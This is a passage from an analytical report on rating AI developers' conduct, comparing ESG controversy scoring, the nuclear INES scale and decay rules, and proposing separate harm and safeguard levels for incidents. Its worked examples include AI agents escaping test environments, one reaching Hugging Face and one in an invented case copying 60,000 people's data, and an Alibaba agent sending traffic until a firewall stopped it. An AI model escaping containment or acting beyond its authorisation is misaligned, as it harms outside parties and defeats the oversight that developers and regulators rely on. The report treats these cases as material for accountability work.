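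Separating the two assessments matters most for rich companies. Under the method that Morningstar Sustainalytics introduced, analysts adjust financial risk for the company's financial health, so a settlement that would ruin a start-up might add little to Google's assessed risk. The separate impact assessment still counts the victims' losses, but only in the controversy research. Morningstar Sustainalytics (2025) announced that its ESG Risk Rating would consider only an event's financial risk. An AI incident that injured many people and cost its developer little could therefore be a Category 5 controversy and leave the ESG Risk Rating unchanged.

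EthiFinance's *Controversy analysis Methodology* (2025) averages analysts' scores for the impact on the company, the impact on stakeholders and the company's level of responsibility, using criteria that range from 1.5 to 5 points. An incident with the maximum for stakeholders and responsibility but the minimum for the company would average 3.8, so a disaster that spared the company's revenue and reputation could not get the 5 that marks a critical case. A conduct score should not average a grave harm with anything that could lower the score.

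Of these providers, ISS STOXX comes closest to grading danger. Its severity indicator covers both actual and potential impact. Analysts use the lowest level, "Potential", when they cannot yet determine the impact or the company's involvement. In cases about military supplies, however, a company can reach "Severe", the second-highest level, before anyone has come to harm, if it has supplied equipment whose use is likely to violate human rights with critical consequences.

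The release of a dangerous model is similar to such a delivery, so an AI rater has a precedent for treating it as severe before it harms anyone. The escape of an agent is less similar, because nobody can say that harm was the expected result. ISS is also less strict on other subjects. It grades an isolated case of deforestation whose effects have yet to occur as only "Potential".

### How the nuclear industry grades near misses

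The nuclear industry has a more developed way of grading events that hurt nobody. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990. Each of its seven levels is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl and Fukushima reached level 7, and Three Mile Island reached level 5.

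Raters apply three criteria: harm to people and the environment, damage to the barriers that keep radiation inside a facility, and weakening of the facility's "defence in depth", meaning the layers of equipment and procedures that should prevent an accident. The event's level is the worst of the three results. An event that weakens these defences can therefore receive a rating even if no radiation escapes.

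For this third criterion, raters ask how bad the accident could have been and how many safety layers remained. The IAEA has one procedure for operating reactors and a simpler one for other facilities. Under the simpler one, an event is level 3 if the worst possible accident would have reached level 5 or higher and at most one layer remained. It is level 2 if two layers remained and level 1 if three did. If the worst possible accident would have reached only level 1 or 2, the event is rated no higher than level 1, even if every layer was lost. Raters can also raise the rating by one level within these limits if, for example, the event revealed a poor safety culture.

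For example, a 1989 fire at Spain's Vandellòs nuclear plant damaged several safety systems but released no radiation, and INES rates it level 3. Accidents that kill somebody through radiation start at level 4. INES thus caps the ratings of near misses, as MSCI does, but it puts the worst of them directly below fatal accidents.

Grading severity this way works for nuclear plants because engineers know which safety layers a plant should have and can calculate a reactor's worst accident. AI labs choose their own safety layers and often keep them secret, and experts disagree widely about what a given AI model could do. A rater of AI developers would have to use rougher categories for both safety layers and worst-case harm.

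The IAEA also advises against using INES to compare the safety of plants or countries, because small events reach the public unevenly and serious ones are too rare for meaningful statistics. This warning matters for a conduct score, which is meant to compare labs, but it applies mostly to counts and averages. Publishing a level for each incident is safer than averaging the levels and presenting the result as a measure of how safe a lab is.

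### Definitions and scales for AI incidents

AI law mostly defines serious incidents by their results. Under the EU's AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights and a model copying itself out of its developer's control. California and New York include some deception by models, even when nobody gets hurt. A rater cannot use these definitions to rank the incidents that qualify, because they only determine whether a company has to report.

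The OECD distinguishes an AI incident, which has caused harm, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to harm, and defines a serious version of each. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also separates harm from near misses when it classifies entries in the AI Incident Database. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to score the severity of the harm in that database's entries.

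These schemes would help a rating team sort its cases. But a label such as "hazard" or "near miss" does not indicate how close the event came to causing harm, or how many safeguards had failed by then. INES covers both, so it is the better model for an AI developer's internal incidents.

### A scale with two tracks

A rater could give every incident two numbers, one for the harm done and one for the safeguards that failed. It would publish them side by side and never add them together.

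The harm level can be the number of digits in the count of people harmed, plus 0 for minor and treatable harm, 2 for serious and lasting harm, or 4 for death and other irreversible harm. If a case involves several kinds of harm, its level is the highest result among them. An incident that harmed nobody outside the company gets 0.

One death is therefore level 5, 2,000 deaths are level 8 and 2 million are level 11. MSCI would call both 2,000 and 2 million deaths very severe. The formula treats one death as about as bad as 100 lasting injuries or 10,000 minor ones. That is a value judgement, and people who reject it can change the added points. For financial losses, the rater can count people who lose their livelihood or most of their savings as seriously harmed.

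The safeguard level depends on how bad the event could have become and on what ended it:

| What ended the event | Could have harmed a few people | Could have harmed many people | Could have been catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safeguard, with at least one more in reserve | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| The last safeguard | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Luck, outsiders or nothing at all | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The rater should add one level if the developer knew about the weakness or if the same safeguard had failed before, which makes 5 the maximum. The threshold in the state laws can define "catastrophic". Two safeguards count separately only if each could have stopped the event on its own. If nobody outside the lab knows how many safeguards were left, the rater should assume that the one that worked was the last, and revise the level if the developer shows otherwise.

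In the Grok case, sexualised images of real children count as irreversible harm. If they show between 1,000 and 9,999 different children, the number has four digits and the harm level is 8. The true number could put the level at 7 or 9, so the rater should also publish that range. No safeguard stopped the images before they reached the public, and X restricted the feature only after governments and journalists intervened. The failure could and did harm many people, but it was unlikely to cause a catastrophe as the state laws define it. The safeguard level is therefore 3. It would rise to 4 if a court or regulator established that xAI had known its guardrails were inadequate.

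Alibaba's agent gets a harm level of 0, because the only known loss was the company's own computing power. The firewall ended the event, and it is unclear whether anything else would have. An agent that can send traffic across a network could plausibly affect many outsiders, so its safeguard level is 2. A rater who thought this agent was too weak to do that would choose 1.

In a third test, the Hugging Face breach, the harm level is 1 if the rater counts Hugging Face as a single victim that suffered minor harm. The safeguard level starts at 3 because none of OpenAI's safeguards ended the attack and the attack could have affected many people. It rises to 4 because models had broken out of OpenAI's test environments before.

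| Incident | MSCI score | Harm level | Safeguard level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok images | 0 (red), or 1 (orange) if users are held responsible | 8 | 3 |
| Hugging Face breach | 6 (green) | 1 | 4 |
| Alibaba agent | 6 (green) | 0 | 2 |

Unlike MSCI's tables, the two tracks distinguish the breach from the Alibaba incident. They also rank the breach as more severe than the Grok images for failed safeguards but far less severe for harm. Someone worried about today's victims can use the harm score, and someone worried about future loss of control can use the safeguards score.

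Developers could fairly object that the middle step, estimating what might have happened, invites speculation. A rater who fears AI could call almost any escape catastrophic. The best protection is to base the estimate on the model's measured abilities. If tests by the developer or an outside evaluator show that a model can give substantial help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack, its escape could have been catastrophic. If credible tests have ruled this out, the rater should choose a lower column. If the developer tested the model but will not publish the results, the rater should use the results for the developer's most capable released model and note that the model's own results were withheld.

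For open models, the safeguards to count are those applied before release. A developer that released a model in stages and stopped when testers found a problem would have had a safeguard in reserve, unlike one that published everything at once without tests.

Two raters should grade each incident separately before they compare results. If their grades differ by one level, they can publish the range. A larger gap usually means they disagree about a fact, such as whether a second safeguard existed, and they can ask the developer about it.

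## Ageing past incidents

An incident may be strong evidence about a company this year but very weak evidence in five years, once the managers have left and the faulty equipment is gone. Every provider's decay rule allows for this, but the rules differ in what starts the decay and how fast it proceeds, so the same failure could stay on an AI developer's record for one year or for more than four.

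### How providers let incidents expire

MSCI can conclude a case once the company has remedied the problem, the accusers have withdrawn the allegation, or a court or outside investigation has rejected it. If the company has acted but criticism continues, MSCI treats the case as partly concluded. If no new criticism or legal action appears, MSCI may also conclude a moderate case after one year, a severe case after two and a very severe case after three, "regardless of any additional actions taken by the company".

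MSCI archives a case and removes it from the company's profile one year after concluding it. MSCI archives minor cases one year after opening them, without first concluding them.

Morningstar Sustainalytics typically archives an incident after three years without an update, but an analyst can keep it indefinitely if it belongs to an ongoing pattern of similar incidents. Sustainalytics' 2024 methodology made a further exception for long-running, high-impact incidents, which counted until they no longer posed a risk to the company.

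The older of LSEG's two scores counts incidents by financial year. LSEG carries an incident into the following year only if something new happens, such as a lawsuit or a fine. An incident from the last month of the year can therefore drop out at the same time as one from the first month, even though it is eleven months more recent.

LSEG's newer model avoids this by weighting each incident by its age:

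weight = 1 − (age in days ÷ 730)

An incident's weight falls to one half after a year and zero after two. The category score falls more slowly at first because LSEG takes the logarithm of the weighted count of incidents. After a year, a lone incident still produces about 58 per cent of its original score.

RepRisk's index also declines continuously, after staying constant for 14 days following a significant incident. It falls by 25 points every two months until it reaches 25, then declines more slowly, taking up to 18 more months to reach zero. A company that started at 60 would reach 25 in a little over three months.

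RepRisk also publishes a peak value, the highest level of the index in the past two years, and bases its letter rating partly on this peak. The peak stays at 60 for two years and then falls as the index did two years earlier, so a single incident can affect the letter rating for almost four years.

The table follows one very severe incident for which the company was directly responsible. In this example, the company has no other cases and repairs nothing, and nobody reports on the incident again. The starting value of 60 for RepRisk is invented, since the real one would depend on the company's history and on who reported the incident.

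| Measure | At once | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCI score (0 is worst, 10 means no cases) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Sustainalytics category (5 is worst) | 5 | 5 | 5 | Archived | Archived |
| LSEG older score | Counts | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| LSEG newer score, weight of the incident | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RepRisk index (100 is worst) | 60 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
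| RepRisk two-year peak | 60 | 60 | 60 | 13 | 0 |

After two years, an investor using MSCI would still see the worst possible score, while one using RepRisk's current index would see zero.

If an issue recurs in the same country after six weeks, the repeat interrupts the decline of RepRisk's index, but it adds less than the first incident did because of the novelty criterion. This discount for repeats would suit a conduct score poorly, as would RepRisk's lower sensitivity to companies with long records. A criterion based on location also makes little sense for software that people use worldwide.

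### MSCI's changes of October 2025

MSCI's current timelines are recent. Under the rules it published in April 2025 (MSCI, 2025), only moderate and severe cases could close after two years without criticism. A very severe case stayed open until the company had dealt with it. The table shows how long a case took to disappear if the company did nothing and the criticism stopped.

| Severity | Before October 2025 | Since October 2025 |
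|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 year after opening | 1 year after opening |
| Moderate | 3 years | 2 years |
| Severe | 5 years | 3 years |
| Very severe | No limit | 4 years |

The earlier rules also barred MSCI from concluding a case during a relevant lawsuit or investigation, or while affected people were still criticising the company. The current text still allows MSCI to close a case on the basis of silence only if there is no reported criticism or legal action, but it no longer mentions investigations separately.

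MSCI dropped two other rules in October 2025. Under the first, it kept some high-profile cases on a company's profile as a "historical concern", without letting them affect the score. Under the second, it took one point off a company's score for a theme, such as product safety, if the company had three or more non-minor cases in that theme. The deduction did not apply to companies that already scored 0 or 1. Without it, a company with ten moderate cases gets the same score as a company with one.

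MSCI had already dropped a more useful distinction in June 2022. Until then its analysts classified a case as structural if it pointed to poor culture or weak oversight, with signs such as a history of ignoring warnings, and as non-structural if it looked like bad luck or the work of rogue employees. An ongoing severe case scored 1 if it was structural and 2 if it was not. The Hugging Face breach, which followed several missed warnings at OpenAI, would have been a good candidate for the structural label.

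MSCI lists the October changes as "minor model changes" and gives no reasons for them, but they fit a wider plan. In the same month, MSCI (2025) announced that a new version of its main ESG rating, due in the first half of 2026, would reduce the impact of concluded controversies. A plausible reason is that MSCI sells its controversy scores as a guide to reputational risk, and a company's reputation tends to recover when people stop talking about an incident.

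Closing cases after a period without new allegations also lets a provider drop a disputed case without deciding who was right. The Jewish Federation of Cape Cod's *Coalition Applauds MSCI's Actions to Safeguard Against Bias in ESG ratings* welcomed MSCI's removal of several Israel-related controversies that had drawn no new allegations for some time. A reader of MSCI's profiles could not have told whether the companies had changed their behaviour, had done nothing wrong, or had dropped out of the news. The statement does not mention the new timelines, so it is not evidence that the coalition caused them.

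### Whether past incidents predict new ones

Shorter timelines would do little harm if old incidents did not help predict the future. The finance researcher Simon Glossner tested whether they do, using more than 80,000 news reports RepRisk had collected on listed American companies between 2007 and 2017. The sample covered 2,848 firms, according to LeCompte's *Poor Firm Management and Stock Returns*. Glossner calculated each firm's past incident rate from how frequent and severe its incidents were, then looked at what happened to the firm afterwards.

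Glossner reported in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *ESG Incidents and Shareholder Value* (2021) that firms with high past incident rates went on to have more incidents and lower operating profits. Portfolios of their shares trailed the market by about 3.5 per cent a year in the United States and by 2.5 per cent in Europe. Investors seem to have underestimated how often these firms would have further incidents. Quantpedia's *ESG Incidents and Shareholder Value* gives abnormal returns of about −0.7 per cent a year around news of later incidents and −1.4 per cent around earnings announcements, which together account for three fifths of the American shortfall.

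Attention bias could explain part of the link between past and future incidents, because some companies attract reporters year after year. The profits and earnings surprises are better evidence, because they do not depend on how many journalists follow a firm. Glossner also warns that some unobserved factor could drive both the incidents and the poor returns, or that firms expecting bad years might cut spending on safety and staff.

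Glossner's study supports keeping a record of past incidents but doesn't show how long to keep them. Glossner measured the rate of incidents at a firm, whereas a rater choosing between a two-year and a five-year limit needs to know how quickly a single incident loses its predictive value. MSCI's methodology includes no such evidence for its own limits.

BP is Glossner's example of a repeat offender. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, its record included a 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery, pipeline leaks in Alaska and frequent safety violations. A rule that dropped incidents three years after they happened would have removed the explosion well before the spill.

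Liang, Sun and Tham (2026), in *Incident-Driven ESG Engagement*, studied the records of a large European asset manager and found that serious incidents prompted it to press companies for changes, partly because the incidents revealed hidden weaknesses. The asset manager also approached the companies' competitors. This is evidence about how investors react and does not test whether incidents recur, but it suggests a reasonable principle for a decay rule: an incident should count for as long as the weakness it revealed is likely to exist.

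### What should start the clock for an AI developer

Frontier developers replace their models within months, so even a two-year window can cover several generations of a product. This is a good reason for an AI incident to expire faster than an oil spill, but only if the cause lies in a particular model. Incidents can also stem from a lab's leadership, its commercial incentives or the security of its test environments, which usually change much more slowly.

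A lack of recent news coverage is an especially poor guide here to whether a problem has been fixed. A lawsuit over a user's death can stay in the news for years, while an agent's escape inside a lab may get a week of coverage and never come up again. A rule that clears incidents once coverage stops would clear the escape first, even if the lab had fixed nothing. RepRisk similarly cautions that the 20-year decline in its reports on oil sands and genetically modified organisms does not necessarily mean that the underlying issues disappeared, since attention may have moved elsewhere.

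A rater could instead let an incident fade with time since the event, with verified repair, or with the replacement of the model.

Ageing incidents by **time** alone is easiest because it requires no access to the company and little judgement. Old incidents eventually stop counting against a lab that has improved, even when nobody can document the improvement, but a lab that does nothing benefits just as much.

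**Verified repair** means that an outsider has tested the fix and published the result. This comes closest to showing whether the incident could happen again. Morningstar Sustainalytics and MSCI already give some credit for repairs, but neither asks for a test of whether they work. For AI agents the test is essential, and it should include variations on the original failure, because an agent blocked from one route out of its test environment may find another.

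Outside evaluators may not have the access they need to verify a repair. The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach could not have started the ageing period, because METR and Redwood Research had agreed not to assess OpenAI's repairs. Labs might also choose lenient evaluators. A rater should accept a verification only from an evaluator who was free to publish a negative result.

**Replacement of the model** suits flaws in the model itself, such as a tendency to give dangerous medical advice. The rater should also wait until the successor passes a test for the flaw, because the same team may train it on similar data and reproduce the problem. Replacing an open model does very little, because people who downloaded the old version can keep using it after a developer such as Mistral or DeepSeek publishes a safer one.

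Replacing the model also doesn't fix the problem when the model was not the main cause. A new version of Grok, for example, would not by itself give xAI the guardrails or the safety staff it reportedly lacked.

### Two labs with the same incident

In an invented example, labs A and B each have an agent that escapes from a test environment in January 2027 and copies 60,000 people's personal data from another company. Regulators open inquiries and close them in March. Both cases would probably be moderate on MSCI's tables.

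Lab A retires the model in April 2027 and changes nothing else. The press loses interest after March. Lab B keeps its model but rebuilds the test environment. An outside evaluator spends several weeks trying to get agents out of it, and reports in July 2027 that the old escape route and its variations no longer work. The agent had copied people's data, and some of those people sue Lab B. Newspapers are still covering the lawsuit in the spring of 2029.

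| Rule | Lab A in April 2029 | Lab B in April 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| MSCI | Archived, score 10 | Partly concluded, score 5 |
| Sustainalytics | On record until March 2030 | On record, with credit for remediation |
| RepRisk index | 0 | Above 0, because of the lawsuit |
| Replacement of the model | Closed since April 2027 | Open |
| Verified repair | Open, at full weight | Fading since July 2027 |

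MSCI and RepRisk would rate Lab A better, although only Lab B has fixed the problem. Replacement gives the same wrong ranking for a different reason. Sustainalytics would treat the labs more alike, and its credit for remediation would at least count in Lab B's favour.

If Lab A's newest model escaped by the same route in May 2029 and did similar damage, MSCI would open a new case and give Lab A a 4, only one point below Lab B. The first escape would no longer appear on Lab A's profile, and even the old deduction for patterns would not have applied, since it required three cases. Under a rule based on verified repair, the first case would still be open, and anyone reading the record in April would have known that nobody had checked the test environment.

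### Choosing a clock for each kind of incident

The harm an incident did and the safeguards that failed should age separately. Later repairs do not undo the harm, so the harm level should stay the same for five years. It should then move to a permanent public history that does not affect the current grade, much like MSCI's abandoned "historical concern" status.

The safeguard level describes a weakness that the developer can fix. It should stay the same until a specific event shows that the weakness has probably gone, and then fall by one level every six months. What that event should be depends on the incident:

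| Kind of incident | What starts the decline of the safeguard level |
|---|---|
| Harm to users from a flaw in the model | The developer retires the model, and its successor passes a test for the same flaw |
| Harm to users or bystanders from missing guardrails | An outsider verifies the new guardrails |
| Criminal misuse of a hosted model | An outsider verifies the improved monitoring |
| Criminal misuse of an open model | Freely available models offer criminals the same help, or the five-year limit applies |
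| Security breach at the developer | An outsider verifies the repair |
| Model acting beyond its authorisation | An outsider verifies the new controls or test environment |
| Broken public commitment | The developer meets the commitment |
| Cover-up or retaliation against staff | Nothing, so the full five years apply |

Cover-ups get the strictest treatment because they reflect decisions by managers, and no technical test can show that managers would decide differently next time. Replacing the chief executive may be a good sign, but the company could keep everyone else who took part.

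If nobody verifies a repair, the safeguard level should stay in force for five years, which was also MSCI's old limit for an inactive severe case. Both the five years and the six-month step are judgements. Time should count towards the five-year limit only while the rater can see enough of the company to notice a repeat. If a lab answers no questions and admits no evaluators, five years without a known repeat is weak evidence of improvement, and the case should stay open.

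The Hugging Face breach has a safeguard level of 4. If an evaluator confirmed in January 2027 that OpenAI's new test environment held, the level would fall to 3 in July 2027 and reach 0 in January 2029. Without that confirmation, it would stay at 4 until July 2031. The Grok images have a safeguard level of 3, which could reach 0 eighteen months after an outsider verified the new guardrails. Their harm level of 8 would count until January 2031 either way.

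If the same weakness causes another incident, the old safeguard level should return in full, even if it had already declined to 0, and the new incident should get the extra level for a safeguard that had failed before. The rater can do this only if closed cases stay searchable, so removing them from the company's profile, as MSCI does, would be a mistake.

Developers may object that five years is a long time in their industry, and that a lab can change almost completely in half that time. Such a lab can usually start the decline sooner by letting an outsider test the repair. The objection is stronger for small developers, which may struggle to find or pay an evaluator. The rater could help them by publishing the test it would accept and by taking results from university researchers as well as specialist firms.

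## Joining the incident record to the policy grade

A rater now has a list of graded incidents for each developer, and usually a grade for the developer's policies. ESG providers handle the two in four ways: they publish them as separate scores, discount the policy score based on the incidents, average the two, or let a grave incident override everything else.

Two hypothetical developers show how much the choice matters. Alder has detailed safety policies and a policy score of 80 out of 100, while Birch has thin policies and a score of 40. Each then has an equally serious incident and receives a conduct score of 20.

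| Design | Alder | Birch | Points Alder loses | Points Birch loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 80 for policy, 20 for conduct | 40 for policy, 20 for conduct | 0 | 0 |
| Discount of 40% | 48 | 24 | 32 | 16 |
| Average | 50 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Cap at 30 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 10 |

Every design that produces a single number takes more points from Alder than from Birch for the same incident, mainly because Birch had fewer points to lose. One can also defend the larger deduction by arguing that Alder promised more and then broke its word.

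### Separate scores

MSCI's controversy score is the clearest example of a separate score. Each theme takes the score of its worst case, each pillar (environmental, social or governance) takes the score of its worst theme, and the company takes the score of its worst pillar. In MSCI's illustration, a company has one red-flag case over child labour and two yellow-flag cases over workplace safety. The company gets a red flag, and an investor can trace it through the levels to the child labour case. A company's policies neither open nor close a case, so Alder and Birch would get the same score.

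The advantage is that readers can see that Alder's conduct falls 60 points short of its policies, and that Birch behaved just as badly after promising less. The gap would be a poor basis for a ranking, though, because Birch, with a gap of only 20 points, would rank well above Alder despite identical conduct.

Readers must then decide how much each score matters, and many will look at only one. Alder would presumably advertise the 80. An investor deciding whether to hold a share needs some rule for combining the scores, so most providers also sell a combined score.

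### Discounts

Sustainalytics applies its discount to the management score, the part of its ESG Risk Rating that covers how well a company handles an issue. According to Sustainalytics, a Category 3 event generally cuts this score by 25 per cent, a Category 4 event by 25 to 50 per cent, and a Category 5 event by 50 per cent or more. Alder's fall from 80 to 48, a 40 per cent cut, would fit Category 4. Because a Category 4 event can lead to the same 25 per cent cut as a Category 3 event, the analyst's choice within the range can matter as much as the category.

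For companies that Sustainalytics covers in full, the discount applies only to the issues connected with the event. A data breach, for example, would lower the management score for data privacy but not for carbon emissions. For companies under its simpler framework, the discount applies to the whole management score.

In September 2025, Morningstar Sustainalytics stopped counting Category 1 and 2 events in its ratings, though it still shows them in the report (*ESG Risk Rating Methodology Update*, 2025). This is a reasonable way to keep trivial complaints from affecting a score, but it would work badly for grading AI developers, because an incident in which an agent escaped without hurting anyone could appear in the report and have no effect on the rating.

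S&P Global's discount also depends on how the company responded. S&P Global's *Media & Stakeholder Analysis* (2021) gives each case a score according to this table, in which 0 is worst:

| Company's response | Major case | Medium case | Minor case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No communication and no measures | 0 | 40 | 70 |
| Communication, but no measures or only partial ones | 10 | 50 | 70 |
| Appropriate measures, not made public | 20 | 60 | 80 |
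| Appropriate measures, made public | 30 | 60 | 80 |

The case score determines a multiplier, which is 60 per cent for scores of 40 or more and rises steadily to 80 per cent for a score of 0. Because it rises with severity, the multiplier presumably sets how much a company loses:

percentage lost = multiplier × (100 − case score)

On this reading, a company that ignores a major case loses 80 per cent of the points for each affected criterion, such as business ethics or supply chain management. It loses 36 per cent for a medium case that it ignores and 12 per cent for a minor case that it handles well.

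One case can affect up to six criteria but leaves the rest of the score unchanged, so a large discount on one criterion can have a mild effect on the company's total. Suppose that Alder's and Birch's incident is major, that both ignore it, and that the affected criteria make up a quarter of the total score. If each developer scores evenly across all criteria, both lose 20 per cent of their total scores, leaving Alder with 64 and Birch with 32.

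S&P Global published a newer guidebook in 2024, so the exact percentages may have changed. According to its guidance on 2025 scores, controversies can still change a company's result.

Two features of the 2021 rules would be useful for AI. First, S&P Global opens a case when an incident shows that a company acted inconsistently with its stated policies, and a conduct score should catch the same inconsistency. Second, it generally doesn't consider a response appropriate if the company only pays compensation, does the minimum that a court ordered, dismisses the responsible employees or vaguely promises to improve internal policies. By the same standard, an AI developer that settled a lawsuit and published a new safety statement would get credit only for partial measures.

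The severity ratings would need replacing because S&P Global judges a case by the breach of policy, the cost to the company and the damage to its reputation, and does not separately assess how badly the victims suffered.

The best argument for a discount is that policies are claims, and their grades should fall when conduct casts doubt on them. If a developer's agents escape from its test environment, readers have reason to trust its containment policy less. The discount is easiest to defend when it applies to the policy that failed. It makes less sense to mark down a developer's whistleblowing policy because its chatbot gave dangerous medical advice.

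A discounted score of 48 also looks the same as a 48 for a developer with mediocre policies and no incidents. A customer choosing between the two developers would want to know which one had incidents.

### Averages

LSEG's older model, which remains in use, calculates a combined score from the policy score and the controversy score. In LSEG's current version, the combined score is the average of the two if the controversy score is lower than the policy score. Otherwise the combined score equals the policy score. Both cases fit one formula, in which P is the policy score and C the controversy score:

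combined score = (P + the lower of P and C) ÷ 2

The condition stops a clean record from raising a company's score. LSEG gives every company without controversies a controversy score of 100, so a plain average would have given Birch a 70 before its incident, only because nobody had reported a controversy. LSEG's rule is the right one for AI developers that few journalists follow.

But under the same condition, some incidents don't lower the grade of a company with poor policies. In LSEG's table of water utilities, a company with a policy score of 64 and a controversy score of 25 falls to 44. Another company, with a policy score of 42 and a controversy score of 75, was also involved in a controversy but keeps its 42. Likewise, if Alder and Birch each had a milder incident that gave them a conduct score of 60, Alder would drop to 70 and Birch would stay at 40.

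LSEG's controversy scores are also percentile ranks within an industry. If nine AI developers were ranked this way and no two had the same record, the best would score 94 and the worst 6, however well or badly the group had behaved. An AI rater should instead use fixed standards for conduct, as the Future of Life Institute does for its grades.

The new model that LSEG launched in March 2026 takes controversies out of the main score altogether. The core score assesses policies, systems and processes on a scale from 0 to 5 and ignores news reports. Customers who want more can use one of three "Plus" scores, two of which include controversies. For the version that covers risk, LSEG adjusts the core score by this amount:

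adjustment = −0.476 × controversy score + 0.337 × (country risk score − 3.12)

A high country risk score means the company operates in countries with low ESG risk. The controversy score runs from 0 to 5, so the deduction for controversies is at most 2.4 points. One grave incident will usually lead to a much smaller deduction, because LSEG averages ten categories of controversy. If an incident brought one category to its maximum and the others stayed at 0, the average would be 0.5 and the deduction about 0.24 points, before LSEG's correction for company size. On a scale of 100, Alder's score would drop from 80 to about 75.

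Birch would lose even less, because LSEG shrinks the deduction when the total adjustment is negative and a company's core score is below the median of 2.34. LSEG reasons that bad news about a company with a low score adds little information, which may be true for investors who already avoid the company. A public scorecard should not use this rule, because it would treat the developers with the weakest policies most leniently after an incident.

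The most comprehensive Plus score also rewards companies for green revenues and sustainable bonds. A company that earned the maximum for both would gain 2.5 points before scaling, enough to cancel the largest possible deduction for controversies. The AI equivalent would be a developer that offset the deduction for a user's death by funding safety research. The research may be valuable, but it should be scored separately.

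LSEG's Elena Philipova said in A-Team Insight's *LSEG Rebuilds ESG Scoring From Scratch* that investors had too often had to either accept a provider's score as it stood or build their own model. The new design lets them choose the components. LSEG will sell the old and new scores side by side until at least the end of 2027, so it will offer one main score that reflects a company's scandals and another that does not.

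### Overrides

Many investors exclude companies that fail MSCI's screens for international norms. For these investors, the screens work as an override, because no policy can make up for a red flag on a subject the norm covers.

Whether a company passes can depend on the norm used. MSCI has five screens, based on the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, the UN Global Compact, the UN's principles on business and human rights, and two sets of labour standards. Cases about product safety or customers' privacy count only under the OECD screen. If a chatbot contributed to many deaths and MSCI filed the case under product safety, the developer would fail the OECD screen but could still pass the other four. MSCI warns that a company that passes may still face relevant allegations.

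None of these norms was written to cover AI agents that escape, so a rater of AI developers would need to write its own trigger, such as a safeguard level of 4 or more, or a serious breach of the developer's published commitments.

S&P's indices have two kinds of override. According to Steadman and Perrone, who worked on them at S&P, the S&P 500 ESG Index excludes companies that do not comply with the UN Global Compact, as well as makers of tobacco and controversial weapons. A committee can also remove a company from the Dow Jones Sustainability Indices at any time if it decides that the company no longer behaves consistently with its ESG score. The second kind leaves more to judgement, but it can deal with incidents that nobody foresaw when writing the rules.

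An override is easy to explain, and a company cannot raise its capped grade by improving its documents. However, the override hides any differences between policy grades above the cap. With a cap of 30, Alder's careful policies and Birch's thin ones produce the same grade. Alder would also gain nothing from improving its policies until the cap expired, whereas each additional policy point would raise its grade by 0.6 points under the discount and 0.5 points under the average.

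A company can also lose its whole grade over a small disagreement, such as whether xAI or its users were responsible for the Grok images. A rater should therefore apply an override only when the facts meet its highest standard of proof, even if it lets weaker evidence affect the ordinary conduct score.

### Tesla and the S&P 500 ESG Index

Tesla's removal from the S&P 500 ESG Index in May 2022 resulted from a discount and a threshold, though it looked like an override.

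Tesla had joined the index a year earlier. S&P Dow Jones Indices (2021) gave its ESG score as 22 out of 100, with 28 for environmental matters, 49 for governance and 6 for social matters. This was enough because the index does not require a good score. S&P Dow Jones Indices (2020) explained before Tesla joined that one of the index's rules screens out the bottom quarter of companies in each industry worldwide.

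S&P then identified two controversies, according to Fortune (2022). One concerned claims of racial discrimination and poor working conditions at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California. The other concerned crashes linked to Tesla's Autopilot driver assistance, as Reuters' Kerber and Jin (2022) reported. S&P said in its announcement, later quoted by the Tesla news site Teslarati, that both events lowered the company's score "at the criteria level" and then its overall score.

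S&P also cited Tesla's lack of a low-carbon strategy and problems with its code of conduct. Other carmakers were improving at the same time. Tesla ended up in the bottom quarter of its industry, and the rule removed it automatically.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, responded that "ESG is a scam". Some of the public anger came from the comparison with oil companies. In the same update, S&P added the oil refiner Phillips 66, although it also dropped Chevron. S&P compares companies in the index only with others in their industry, so it could include an oil refiner while removing a maker of electric cars.

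A discount also takes few points from a company that already scores badly. If the controversies had affected only Tesla's social criteria, even an 80 per cent cut would have lowered its social score of 6 by fewer than 5 points. Tesla could have lost many more points under governance, where S&P usually files breaches of business ethics and failures of risk management.

In *Tesla returns to S&P 500 ESG index with more environmental disclosures*, Kerber (2023) attributed the company's return in May 2023 to those disclosures. They helped Tesla regain a place it had lost partly because of discrimination claims and car crashes. A combined score is designed to let gains in one area offset problems in another, and it doesn't show whether conditions at the factory or the safety of the cars had improved.

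Outsiders could not tell from the removal alone whether Tesla would have stayed in the index without the two controversies. S&P could have shown this by publishing the score with and without them. A rater of AI developers should publish both versions of the grade whenever incidents change it.

### The worst case or the sum of all cases

Each of these designs needs a single grade for a developer's incidents, and providers disagree on how to get one from several cases. MSCI takes the worst case. S&P Global adds up the points lost in cases that affect the same criterion. In its example, price fixing, bribery allegations and anti-competitive behaviour each score 80, losing 20 points from 100, so the combined score is 40.

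Adding up the cases reflects a pattern of incidents that the worst case alone does not, but it can also give very different records the same score. Five minor cases that a company handled well would add up to a score of 0, the same as one major case that it ignored. This would hurt large developers most because they attract the most reports. Using only the worst case reduces this problem, although a company with many incidents is still more likely to have a terrible one.

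LSEG's new model adds incidents within a category on a logarithmic scale, so each one counts for less than the one before. For business ethics, one fresh incident gives a category score of about 1.5 out of 5, two give 2.3 and four give 3.4. The formula counts incidents without grading their severity. The declining weights also have the same flaw as RepRisk's discount for repeat incidents.

An Australian guide to ethical shopping adds up praise as well as criticism. Under the rules in *Methodology in detail*, full praise is worth 2 points and full criticism −2, and no single subject, such as workers' rights or climate change, can contribute more than 3 points either way. A company can therefore make up for a serious criticism with praise for something else. Only a call for a boycott counts as an F instead of a number of points.

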